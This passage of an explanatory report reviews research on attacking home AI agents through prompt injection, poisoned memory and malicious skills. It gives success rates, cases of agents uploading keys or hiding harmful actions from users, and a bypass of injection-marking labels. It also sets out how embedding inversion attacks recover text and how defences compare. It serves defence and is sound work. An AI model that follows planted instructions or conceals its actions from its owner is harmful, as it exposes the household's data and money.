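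- **Identity** covers the agent's persona and rules and the owner's profile. In one case, the researchers listed their own web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded passwords and keys there when asked to back up its settings.
- **Capability** means installed skills, which a later section covers.

The researchers tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and repeated the whole set five times. They counted a success only if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

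| State poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate of harmful actions still more than tripled under every kind of poisoning. It took the harmful action in 80 percent of cases when the false claim was in its own notes, stored in MEMORY.md, compared with 40 percent when the claim was only in the current chat.

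The researchers planted the false memories by sending prompts to the agent over Telegram, as its owner would, rather than by hiding them in documents. The table therefore shows what happens after the false memories are in place. An attacker who can only send the household an email would first have to plant them.

The team then tried defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that did worst under poisoning. GuardianClaw, in the last two rows, is a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before it acts. As one item on the list, the agent checks whether the action traces back to a clear instruction from the owner.

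| Defence | Not poisoned | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts added to MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules added to AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw installed | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| GuardianClaw loaded in every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

Installing the checklist did little because the agent didn't open it unprompted. Even when the agent loaded it, the checklist couldn't stop most malicious skills, whose scripts run without the model reading them.

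### PASB: smaller models and standard attacks

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB) and ran it on OpenClaw. They collected 131 skills that an attacker might want to trigger, such as sending email, moving money or exporting data. In each test, the user made a harmless request, and the first tool's result contained an injection. The attack succeeded if the agent then called the attacker's chosen skill.

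The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. All three are old, but people run models the size of the two open ones at home. The strongest attack, which combined several standard tricks, succeeded in 66.8 percent of tests on Llama, 52.7 percent on Qwen and 61.9 percent on GPT-4o mini. Putting special delimiters around the input roughly halved those rates. A "sandwich" of protective text around the prompt lowered them to between 17 and 22 percent.

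Another 160 cases tested memory. Without a defence, an attacker could change a chosen entry in long-term memory in 60 to 72 percent of cases. Instructions restricting what the agent may do cut this to between 17 and 20 percent. As in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, the attacker made these changes by prompting the agent directly.

### Marking, filtering and training

The delimiters in PASB mark untrusted text. OpenClaw also does this by labelling some external content as untrusted, and it removes copies of the label from the content itself. McCauley and colleagues bypassed this defence with labels that differed slightly from the real ones. The filter did not recognise the altered labels, but the model still responded to them. Marking is worth having because it adds almost no overhead and stops crude attacks, but an attacker can read OpenClaw's code and write text that evades it.

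Classifiers, which try to spot injections before the model reads them, have a similar weakness. EchoLeak got past one because it was worded like office mail. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 35 percent of 935 ordinary injections and none of 108 attacks that forged data.

Training models to resist injections has achieved more. On those same 935 injections, an agent running GPT-5.2 with no extra defence gave way only 0.2 percent of the time. But those 935 came from an existing public test set, and results on such sets can be misleading. In *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), a recent model resisted every older case selected for the test but failed on 17.5 percent of newly generated ones. The reported rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 new cases, so the exact rate is uncertain.

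People who can adapt their attacks are an even harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Most successes required the agent to take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

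Even if each attempt had only a 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Someone emailing the household would probably do worse than the contestants, who could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could try again after each failure.

A home system's resistance to these attacks depends heavily on its model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. An owner who replaces a leading cloud model with a local one for privacy may therefore lose much of this resistance. The contest's models date from late 2025, but according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held further rounds through August 2026, so tests against newer models exist.

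### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Marking, classifiers and training all depend on a model judging text correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which the success rate of attacks on such defences rose from near zero to over 90 percent once the attackers adapted. In the paper's own small test of a defence that runs outside the model and controls its actions, fixed attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6 percent.

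CaMeL is the best-known design that works outside the model. Suppose the owner asks the agent to find out when the boiler warranty ends and email the date to the installer. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the warranty, extract the date, look up the installer's address and send the message. A second model, which has no tools, reads the warranty and returns the date. A hidden instruction in the warranty to forward the bank statements can't add a step to the program.

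Even with the two models separated, planted text can still make the second one return a false date or account number. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid sending mail to an address that came from a document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

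Choi and colleagues measured the downsides of this protection by testing GPT-5.2 on simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. The attacks in the table forged data.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
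| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted text determines which branch of the program runs. When the two models were separated without any tracking, 25 percent of the attacks succeeded. Looser tracking lowered this only to 23.1 percent, partly because a bug dropped the labels on values the second model had extracted.

Most households would not keep an assistant that completes barely a third of its tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* found a similar loss of usefulness. CaMeL let through 2.5 percent of the new attacks and kept 27.5 percent of the usefulness, while a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5 percent and kept 90 percent. If there were only 40 cases, PromptArmor missed three attacks and CaMeL missed one, a gap too small to show which was safer. The attacks also may not have been tailored to PromptArmor.

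A household can get some of CaMeL's benefit more simply by splitting the work between two agents. One reads and summarises strangers' documents but has no tools or lasting memory. The other can send mail but never opens those documents. The owner passes the few needed facts between them by hand, which is tedious for daily use but reasonable for payments.

### Confirming actions and memory changes

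The simplest check is to make the agent ask its owner before it sends, pays for, deletes or runs anything. McCauley and colleagues recommend this for OpenClaw, and it would have interrupted their attack. The check works only if the owner can tell a bad request from a good one. *Your Agent, Their Asset* counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, which assumes that the owner would have said no.

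Choi and colleagues show how asking the user for approval can fail to stop an attack. They attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with a proposed code change whose description included a forged record of a safe review. All three asked the user before accepting the change, but the forgery had already misled the model, so the reasoning it showed the user made the malicious change look safe. A second AI that checked the agent's actions referred only 14 of the 108 forged-data attacks to a human, and gave the real reason in only one of those.

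The confirmation should therefore come from ordinary code and not from the model's description of what it is doing. For a payment, it would show the amount, the exact account number and the document that number came from, with a warning if the household had never paid that account. Asking only about consequential actions also helps, because an owner who has to approve every file the agent opens will soon stop reading the requests.

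Changes to memory deserve the same treatment. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction telling the agent to show any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87 percent to 5 percent, but the share of harmless changes also fell, from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 13.2 percent depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the protection effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn. That seems too pessimistic for a home system, where the owner could presumably have quickly approved many of the missing updates. The experiment didn't test whether owners would approve the right ones.

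The instruction was in AGENTS.md, which the agent can edit, and a malicious script would ignore it. McCauley and colleagues propose a separation that the agent cannot bypass, in which the owner approves changes to its skills, tools and standing instructions. On the household's laptop, the agent could run under an account that can read those files but not write to them. It could put proposed changes in a separate file for the owner to copy across.

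Few households will review every note an agent makes about their taste in films, but a person needs to check any entry that contains an account number, an email or web address, a trusted source or a standing order to act. For memories already saved, Microsoft advises looking through the list from time to time and deleting anything the owner doesn't remember creating.

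## What a leaked embedding reveals

An embedding looks anonymous because nobody can read a name or a date in it. The boiler warranty, for example, becomes a list of 768 numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction" because they keep a text's meaning and discard its wording. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports that vector database services have told customers storing embeddings is safe, which encourages customers to upload private data.

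The assumption is wrong. Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, wholly or in part, from its embedding, and it works well on short texts.

A thief who takes the household's whole vector store doesn't need inversion, because the store keeps each chunk's text beside its embedding. Inversion matters when embeddings leak without the text. An owner might rent an online vector database and send it only embeddings, or encrypt the stored text but leave the embeddings readable so that search still works. An index may also keep embeddings of documents that the owner has deleted.

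### Why an embedding can be turned back into text

An embedding model *f* turns a text *x* into an embedding *e* = *f*(*x*). The attacker has *e* and wants *x*, or something close to it. No formula runs *f* backwards, but an embedding is large enough to hold the wording of a short text. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each holds 24,576 bits, while a text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most about 480. This doesn't prove that the model kept the wording.

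The attacker can also check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with *e*. The same text always gives practically the same embedding, so a guess that matches is very probably right. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to try them all, so inversion attacks are ways of searching efficiently.

### How vec2text corrects its guesses

Morris and colleagues published the best-known attack, vec2text, in 2023. It uses two fairly small language models, which the attacker first trains on a large collection of texts and their embeddings. The attack then goes as follows:

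1. The first model, called the inverter, turns the stolen embedding *e* into a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the same embedding model that produced *e*, which gives a new embedding, *ê*.
3. The attacker subtracts one from the other to get *e* − *ê*.
4. The second model, called the corrector, receives *e*, *ê*, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
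5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop getting closer to *e* or a set number of rounds is over.

Suppose the stolen embedding is (2, 2, 1) and the first guess, "The boiler warranty lasts until May", has the embedding (1, 2, 2). Both embeddings have length 3, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.889. The difference is (1, 0, −1), so the right text's embedding has a larger first number and a smaller third one. The corrector has learned from its training examples which changes of wording tend to produce such a shift, although no single number stands for a month or a name.

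*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment on 1,000 passages, each cut to 32 tokens. It used GTR-base, an open embedding model that also produces 768 numbers. Token overlap in the table measures, from 0 to 100, how many tokens the guess shares with the original passage, regardless of order.

| Stage of the attack | Token overlap, 2023 | Exact recovery, 2023 | Exact recovery, 2025 repeat |
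|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 67 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 correction | 80 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20 corrections | 96 | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 corrections | 97 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections, several guesses kept at each step | 99 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The 92 percent figure therefore holds up. However, Seputis and colleagues used the attack models that the original team had released, so they did not test whether newly trained models would do as well. They also used texts from the same collection the original team had trained on, which favours the attacker.

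Seputis and colleagues then tested the attack on passwords from a real leak, 1,000 at each of three strengths. The attack recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings, and the researchers could not explain why. Each embedding encoded only a password, and a password in the middle of a long letter would be harder to recover.

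### Results on newer embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for three embedding models: GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
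|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the failed attempts still revealed the subject of the text. In one example, the original text was a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. The attack on GTR-base recovered the same question without "in adults", which counts as a failure even though a thief would learn nearly everything from it.

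GTR-base's rates are lower than the 92 percent reported in 2023, but the newer attack was much weaker. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five corrections and kept only one guess at a time, whereas the 2023 team allowed 50 and kept several. They also tested the attack on different kinds of text from those they trained it on. Their rates reasonably estimate what a modest effort can recover, but give little indication of the most a determined attacker could recover.

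The high health figure also needs care. The texts were questions that people might type to a chatbot, selected by words such as "doctor" and "symptom", and none was a medical record. Many such questions begin in the same few ways, so a language model could guess part of the wording without any embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding, which would have measured this effect. They also trained each attack only once. With 800 texts, the 47.4 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from sampling alone, and a second training run might shift it further.

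Training the attack on GTR-base took 32 hours on five professional graphics cards, and attacking 800 texts took about 25 minutes on one card. At that speed, attacking the household's 40,000 embeddings would take about 21 hours, though longer texts would slow the attack. A thief attacking GTR-base can skip the training, because the 2023 team's trained models are public.

### Attacks that need less access

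Vec2text requires a large set of texts paired with their embeddings, as many as 5 million in some versions, and the ability to query the embedding model during the attack. If a household uses an open embedding model, an attacker can meet both requirements by downloading the same model. They can then embed any public text to make the pairs and run as many queries as they like without anyone noticing. Paying customers can also query commercial models, which is how Elaasar and Lopes attacked two of them.

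Later attacks matter more when the attacker has little money, cannot reach the embedding model or doesn't know which one the victim used. Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot query the model but has a few thousand leaked texts with their embeddings. Their attack, TEIA, trains a substitute to imitate the hidden model, then uses the substitute to train the inversion. With 8,000 leaked pairs, the reconstructions matched the original texts only loosely, scoring between 10 and 22 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much wording two texts share in the same order.

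Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of leaked pairs to between one and 1,000. Their attacker first trains a text generator for an embedding model of their own, which took three hours on one graphics card. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with that model too, and looks for a matrix *W* that converts the victim's embeddings, *E*ᵥ, into the attacker's, *E*ₐ:

*E*ᵥ*W* ≈ *E*ₐ

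Ordinary least squares gives *W* in one step, with no further training. The attacker multiplies each stolen embedding by *W* and passes the result to the generator. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, depending on the victim's model. When the texts under attack came from a different collection, the scores fell to between 15 and 22.

Chen and colleagues also report that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, but this overstates the result. One pair scored about 10, while random numbers in place of the embeddings scored 7. With one pair, *W* turns every stolen embedding into a scaled copy of the same vector, so the generator has almost no information for distinguishing one text from another. Thirty pairs, which scored above 20, are a more realistic minimum.

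ZSinvert (2025) needs no leaked pairs and no training for a particular embedding model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), a general language model writes a rough candidate and then repeatedly rewrites it, keeping the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker must still be able to query the victim's embedding model.

Zero2Text, which Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, introduced, also needs no leaked pairs, and it tries to save queries. A small language model proposes the text one token at a time. The attacker embeds all the candidates with a local model but sends only the most promising ones to the victim's. Each reply improves a conversion matrix like ALGEN's, so the attack needs fewer queries as it goes on. It ranks each candidate *i* by a score:

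*S*ᵢ = *Z*(language model's score) + *c* × *Z*(cosine with the stolen embedding)

*Z* puts the two quantities on the same scale. The weight *c* grows as the conversion becomes more accurate, so the attack relies on fluent language at first and on the embedding later.

On 200 web passages, Zero2Text scored between 19 and 26 on ROUGE-L, against 14 to 16 for ALGEN and 8 to 9 for vec2text. Kim and colleagues trained vec2text on only 1,000 texts, which put it at a disadvantage, so the comparison shows which attack does best with limited data. An attacker who can generate millions of text-embedding pairs locally would still do better with vec2text on short texts.

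Vec2text, ZSinvert and Zero2Text send guesses back to the embedding model. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents an attack that reconstructs the text without doing this, so an embedding service could not detect it by watching for suspicious queries.

Raelijohn and colleagues compared six inversion attacks and found that each needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs. Vec2vec, which was not among the six, needs neither. Jha, Zhang and colleagues built it on the idea that different embedding models arrange meanings in much the same pattern, even though their numbers look unrelated (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). If one model places gas bills near electricity bills and far from school letters, another probably does too.

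Vec2vec learns to translate embeddings from the unknown model into those of a model the attacker has. It trains the translator to produce embeddings that are hard to tell from genuine ones, to recover the original embedding when translating back, and to keep nearby embeddings close together. The attacker can then use any inversion method that works on the known model.

Jha and colleagues tested this on 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that for 80 percent of the emails the reconstruction revealed some information, which is a lenient standard. A notice that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a sentence about an upcoming expense statement. Other reconstructions included names of people and companies.

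Vec2vec works better when the stolen collection is larger. With a million embeddings from the unknown model, the translator matched 92 percent of test embeddings to the right text. With 50,000 it matched 81 percent, and with 10,000 it matched 1 percent. The household has 40,000, which is close to the size that gave 81 percent. But the researchers trained the translator on Wikipedia text for both models, whereas a thief would have only embeddings of one family's papers from the unknown model. That mismatch would probably make the translation worse.

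| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the stolen embeddings | Queries to the victim's embedding model | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | A large set of texts with their embeddings | At every correction | Exact wording of many short texts |
| TEIA | 500 to 8,000 leaked pairs | None | Loose approximations, and personal attributes |
| ALGEN | About 30 to 1,000 leaked pairs | None once it has the pairs | Part of the wording and some names |
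| ZSinvert | A general language model | Many | Meaning more than exact wording |
| Zero2Text | A general language model and a local embedding model | A limited number | Part of the wording |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of stolen embeddings and a local embedding model | None | Topics and some details |

A thief who copies the household's disk will usually find the embedding model's name in the settings, and perhaps the model itself. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider can sometimes identify the model by sending the system odd questions, or even random letters, and noting which documents it returns. The attack worked on AnythingLLM, a popular program for home use, even when the chat model refused to answer. But their attacker has a copy of the same documents for comparison, and no stranger has a copy of a family's private papers.

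### Topics, names and membership

An attacker may not need to recover the wording of a text. Working out a property of the text from its embedding, such as its topic or an illness it mentions, is called attribute inference. An attacker who knows the embedding model can do this without any training, by embedding a list of labels such as "divorce", "debt" and "diabetes" and finding the label closest to each stolen embedding.

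Jha and colleagues tried this on 8,192 patient records with 2,673 disease labels. When the attacker knew the model, at least one of the ten closest labels was correct for 76 to 100 percent of the records, depending on the model. A record can have several diseases, which makes a correct match more likely. When vec2vec had to translate from an unknown model of a different design, the figure fell to between 9 and 36 percent, compared with 3 to 20 percent without translation. Huang and colleagues, who had leaked pairs to train on, report 80 to 99 percent accuracy for age, sex and disease in clinical notes.

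Names and numbers are harder to recover than topics. Chen and colleagues counted how many of the names, dates and figures in the original texts reappeared in ALGEN's reconstructions. On a scale where 100 means every item was recovered and none invented, organisations scored 28 to 34, dates 11 to 15, and plain numbers 7 to 29. A thief with only the household's embeddings is therefore much more likely to learn that someone has a heart condition or owes money than an account number.

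Membership inference only tests whether the collection contains a text the attacker already has. The attacker might embed a standard reminder from a debt collector and compare it with all 40,000 stolen embeddings, which takes a laptop seconds. An identical chunk would have a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1. The household's copy would have a different name and amount, and the chunk might begin at a different sentence, so the attacker would have to decide how much similarity counts as a match.

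Such matching can work even between different models. After translating embeddings with vec2vec, Jha and colleagues matched them to the right text out of 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 percent of cases for Wikipedia text. For patient records, the rate ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the pair of models. The right text was always among the candidates, whereas a real attacker would also have to recognise when it was missing.

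### Why longer chunks are harder to reconstruct

The embedding's size is fixed, so a longer text leaves less room for each word. The household's chunks are about 1,600 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, which is at least 20 times as long as the texts that Elaasar and Lopes used.

Exact recovery falls steeply well before that length. On text-embedding-ada-002, the 2023 version of vec2text recovered 60.9 percent of texts at 32 tokens and 8.0 percent at 81. The rate fell partly because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake, but individual tokens also became harder to recover. If each token had been as easy to recover at both lengths, the rate at 81 tokens would have been about 28 percent.

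The partial results hold up better. Both rows of vec2text scores below are for text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings of collections that the attack was mostly not trained on.

| | Short questions (16 tokens) | Web passages (72 tokens) | Wikipedia passages (95 tokens) | Biomedical abstracts (127 tokens) | News articles (128 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap, 2023 | 98.6 | 86.1 | 72.7 | 59.5 | 51.5 |
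| Token overlap, 2025 repeat | 98.5 | 84.9 | 53.0 | 42.7 | 36.4 |

Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used better-trained versions of the attack and smaller samples for some of these tests. Even the lower scores overstate the attack's success on long texts, since common words such as "the" count as matches. At 128 tokens, 50 rounds of correction raised the replication's score on news articles only from 28.0 to 36.4.

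Measurements beyond 128 tokens are scarce. *Rep2Text* (2025) goes to 256, but it inverts a vector from inside a language model rather than a retrieval embedding. Its word-overlap score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and stayed there at 256. By then the exact wording was mostly lost, but a separate score for the topic was still 0.68. If retrieval embeddings behave similarly, a thief who inverts a 400-token chunk of the household's insurance contract will learn that it is an insurance contract and perhaps what it covers, but will not get a readable copy.

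An attack also works best on texts of the length it was trained for. Seputis and colleagues tested two versions of an attack on 32-token texts. The version trained at that length recovered 60.9 percent of them exactly, while the version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8 percent. Having to match the length is a small obstacle, because most owners leave the chunk size at the program's default, which an attacker can look up and train for.

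Some texts in a personal index are short. The last chunk of a letter may be a single sentence, and an agent's memory may hold notes such as "Dad's heart scan moved to 3 May". Some systems also store embeddings of the owner's past questions. These texts are about as short as the ones that vec2text recovers word for word, and they often reveal more than a page of a contract. An owner who sends only embeddings to an outside service should therefore start by excluding the agent's memory and chat history.

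## Protecting stored embeddings

Protecting embeddings does little good if the same store holds the readable text. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, stores "documents", usually plain strings, and returns those that match a query. OpenClaw's memory index almost certainly holds readable text too, since it supports keyword search. Orca Security notes that vector databases often index whole documents and conversations, which tend to contain passwords and keys.

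Embeddings need their own protection only when they leave the machine without the documents they were made from. This happens when a program sends them to an online search service. They might also leak in a crash report, or through a cache that two programs share to avoid computing the same embedding twice.

The household has little need for an online search service. Its embeddings and text total only about 187 megabytes, and a laptop can compare a question with every chunk in a fraction of a second, using about 31 million multiplications. The owner may still want a provider to sync the index across the laptop and phones, but that requires only storage.

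### How noise hides wording and spares search

The simplest defence for embeddings that leave the machine is to blur them. Before uploading an embedding *z*, the owner's software adds a small random number to each of its 768 values and sends the result, *y*:

*y* = *z* + *ε*

The random numbers *ε* come from a Gaussian distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, *σ*, that researchers usually set to 0.01. At that setting, the noise moves a 768-dimensional embedding by about *σ*√768, or 0.28, a large shift for an embedding of length 1.

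Search still works because the noise points in a random direction. The dot product of the question's embedding *q* with the stored one becomes *q* · *z* + *q* · *ε*, and if *q* has length 1, the second term is typically only about 0.01. The noise would therefore rarely change the order of two chunks whose scores differ by 0.045, as the two invoices' scores did in the earlier example. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten collections, the noise never lowered a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 by more than 0.013.

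Noise degrades Vec2text much more, because Vec2text corrects each guess using the difference between the stolen embedding and the guess's embedding. If the attacker has to embed guesses through a service that also adds noise, each embedding has its own noise, and the noise in the difference has a magnitude of about √2 × 0.28, or 0.39. Better guesses shrink the true difference towards zero but don't reduce this noise, so late corrections are based mostly on noise.

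### DAEI: removing the noise first

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built an attack, DAEI, that cleans the embeddings before inverting them. It trains a denoiser *h*, a small neural network that takes *y* and estimates *z*. The attacker has no clean embeddings to check the estimates against, but a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the expected squared error from noisy embeddings alone:

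|*h*(*y*) − *y*|² + 2*σ*² div *h*(*y*) − 768*σ*²

The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the embedding. The second contains div *h*(*y*), which measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. If a denoiser returned its input unchanged, the first term would be 0 and div *h*(*y*) would be 768, so the formula would give 768*σ*², or 0.077. This is the squared size of the noise (0.28²), which is correct because none of the noise was removed. Training searches for a denoiser with a lower value.

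The attack then trains vec2text on the denoised embeddings and tunes the denoiser and vec2text together. At each correction step, it denoises both the stolen embedding and the embedding of its current guess before comparing them.

At first, the denoiser removed only 29 percent of the squared error on GTR-base and 24 percent on GTE-base, another open embedding model, but this was enough to recover much more text. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original.

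| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text, embeddings without noise | 0.625 | 0.439 |
| vec2text trained without noise, noisy embeddings | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| vec2text trained with noise, noisy embeddings | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| DAEI, noisy embeddings | 0.488 | 0.315 |

On GTR-base, DAEI scored 154 percent higher than vec2text trained with noise, but the percentage is so large partly because vec2text's score was low. A more informative comparison is that DAEI reached 78 percent of the score for noise-free embeddings. Even before DAEI, noise hid less of the text than the low BLEU scores suggest. Vec2text trained without noise still scored 0.50 out of 1 on noisy GTR-base embeddings on a separate measure of shared words regardless of order.

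The attacker in DAEI needs to know that the noise is Gaussian and roughly how strong it is. The attacker can estimate the noise level *σ* to within about 1 percent by embedding one text ten times through the noisy service. A wrong estimate weakens the attack only to a limited extent, since an attack trained for *σ* = 0.01 still scored 0.397 when the noise was twice as strong.

The tests used texts of at most 32 tokens, and the attack trained on up to 7 million examples. DAEI scored only 0.079 on news articles, which came from outside the training collections and were longer before the researchers cut them. Vec2text scored only 0.102 on the same articles without noise, so the choice of text hindered the attack more than the noise did. The length of the household's 400-token chunks probably protects them more than noise would.

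In another respect, the experiment understates the risk. Its attacker could query only the noisy service, but a thief can download the household's open embedding model and embed guesses without noise. The thief could also train a denoiser on clean examples, which should work at least as well.

Repeated uploads weaken the defence further. If the owner's software adds fresh noise each time it syncs, a provider that keeps four versions of an embedding can average them and halve the noise. Software that uses this defence should add the noise once and reuse the result at each sync.

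### What other protections hide, and from whom

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise aimed at chosen words | The words the owner lists | Anyone with only the embeddings | Worse search, and little cover for other words |
| Averaging with noise | Much of a prompt's wording | The company running a remote model | The company must adapt its model |
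| Secret scaling | Nothing | Nobody | Easy to undo |
| Secret rotation | The match with a known embedding model | A provider that knows none of the texts | Fails once the attacker can align the embeddings |
| Shadow queries | Documents' exact wording | A provider that stores the embeddings | Ten times as many embeddings |
| Encrypted search | Embeddings and questions | The provider that runs the search | Much slower calculation |
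| Disk encryption | The whole store | Someone with the switched-off laptop | No help while the disk is unlocked |
| Access control | The whole store | Other users and devices | Depends on flawless server code |

Adding noise mainly to the parts of an embedding that reveal sensitive words is an attempt to protect more while distorting less. In SPARSE, a method proposed by Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, the owner lists the sensitive words. SPARSE compares sentences containing those words with the same sentences without them, finds which of the embedding's numbers best distinguish the two versions, and adds most of the noise to those numbers.

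On a test of sentence similarity, SPARSE cut vec2text's recovery of sensitive words from 60 to 19 percent, but it also lowered the task score from 74 to 65. Two earlier methods without SPARSE's targeting left 22 to 23 percent of the words recoverable and lowered the score to 61. In clinical notes, SPARSE cut the recovery of disease names from 70 to 18 percent, while the earlier methods cut it to about 23 percent.

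Noise does more harm to search. On a collection of financial questions, the same noise setting cut recovery of sensitive words from 77 to 32 percent but lowered the ranking score from 34 to 23. A gentler setting kept the score at 33 but let the attack recover 53 percent of those words. The owner also has to anticipate which information will be sensitive. When Tsai and colleagues protected weekday names, recovery of those names fell by 76 percent, but recovery of unrelated words fell by only 12 percent. A family that listed illnesses but not debts for protection would leave the debts mostly readable.

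*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect the prompt that a user sends to a remote model. The user's machine turns the prompt into one embedding per token, averages the embeddings in groups and adds noise. The provider has trained its model to take the result as input. With groups of four, the model answered 90 percent of a set of legal questions correctly, and an attacker's reconstructions of the prompts scored 0.41 on ROUGE-L. With groups of 16, accuracy fell to 76 percent and the reconstruction score to 0.32. The reconstruction scores look high partly because many of the prompts shared a standard opening.

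This method addresses a leak that defences for the search index don't cover, although it can't protect the index itself. If an owner hides the index from one company but uses another company's chat model, they still send that model the five retrieved chunks as plain text with every question.

### Secret transformations

Another proposal is to multiply every stored embedding and every question by the same secret number. Cosine search still works, because scaling leaves angles unchanged. Feng and colleagues point out that the protection fails for the same reason. An attacker can remove the secret number without knowing it by dividing each embedding by its own length, a routine step called normalisation. Suppose the secret number is 7 and the embedding is (2, 2, 1), with length 3. The provider receives (14, 14, 7), with length 21. Dividing either one by its length gives (0.67, 0.67, 0.33).

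A secret rotation is harder to undo. The owner multiplies all stored and query embeddings by a secret matrix that preserves the angles between them, so search results don't change. Normalisation doesn't reverse a rotation. But an attacker who can match enough stored embeddings to known texts, such as a bank's standard letters, can solve for the matrix by least squares, much as ALGEN does between two embedding models. With 768 suitably varied matches, the solution is exact. Vec2vec might work without any matches, since a rotated index is in effect the output of an unfamiliar embedding model. An attacker can also still see which chunks resemble one another.

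### Replacing the document's embedding

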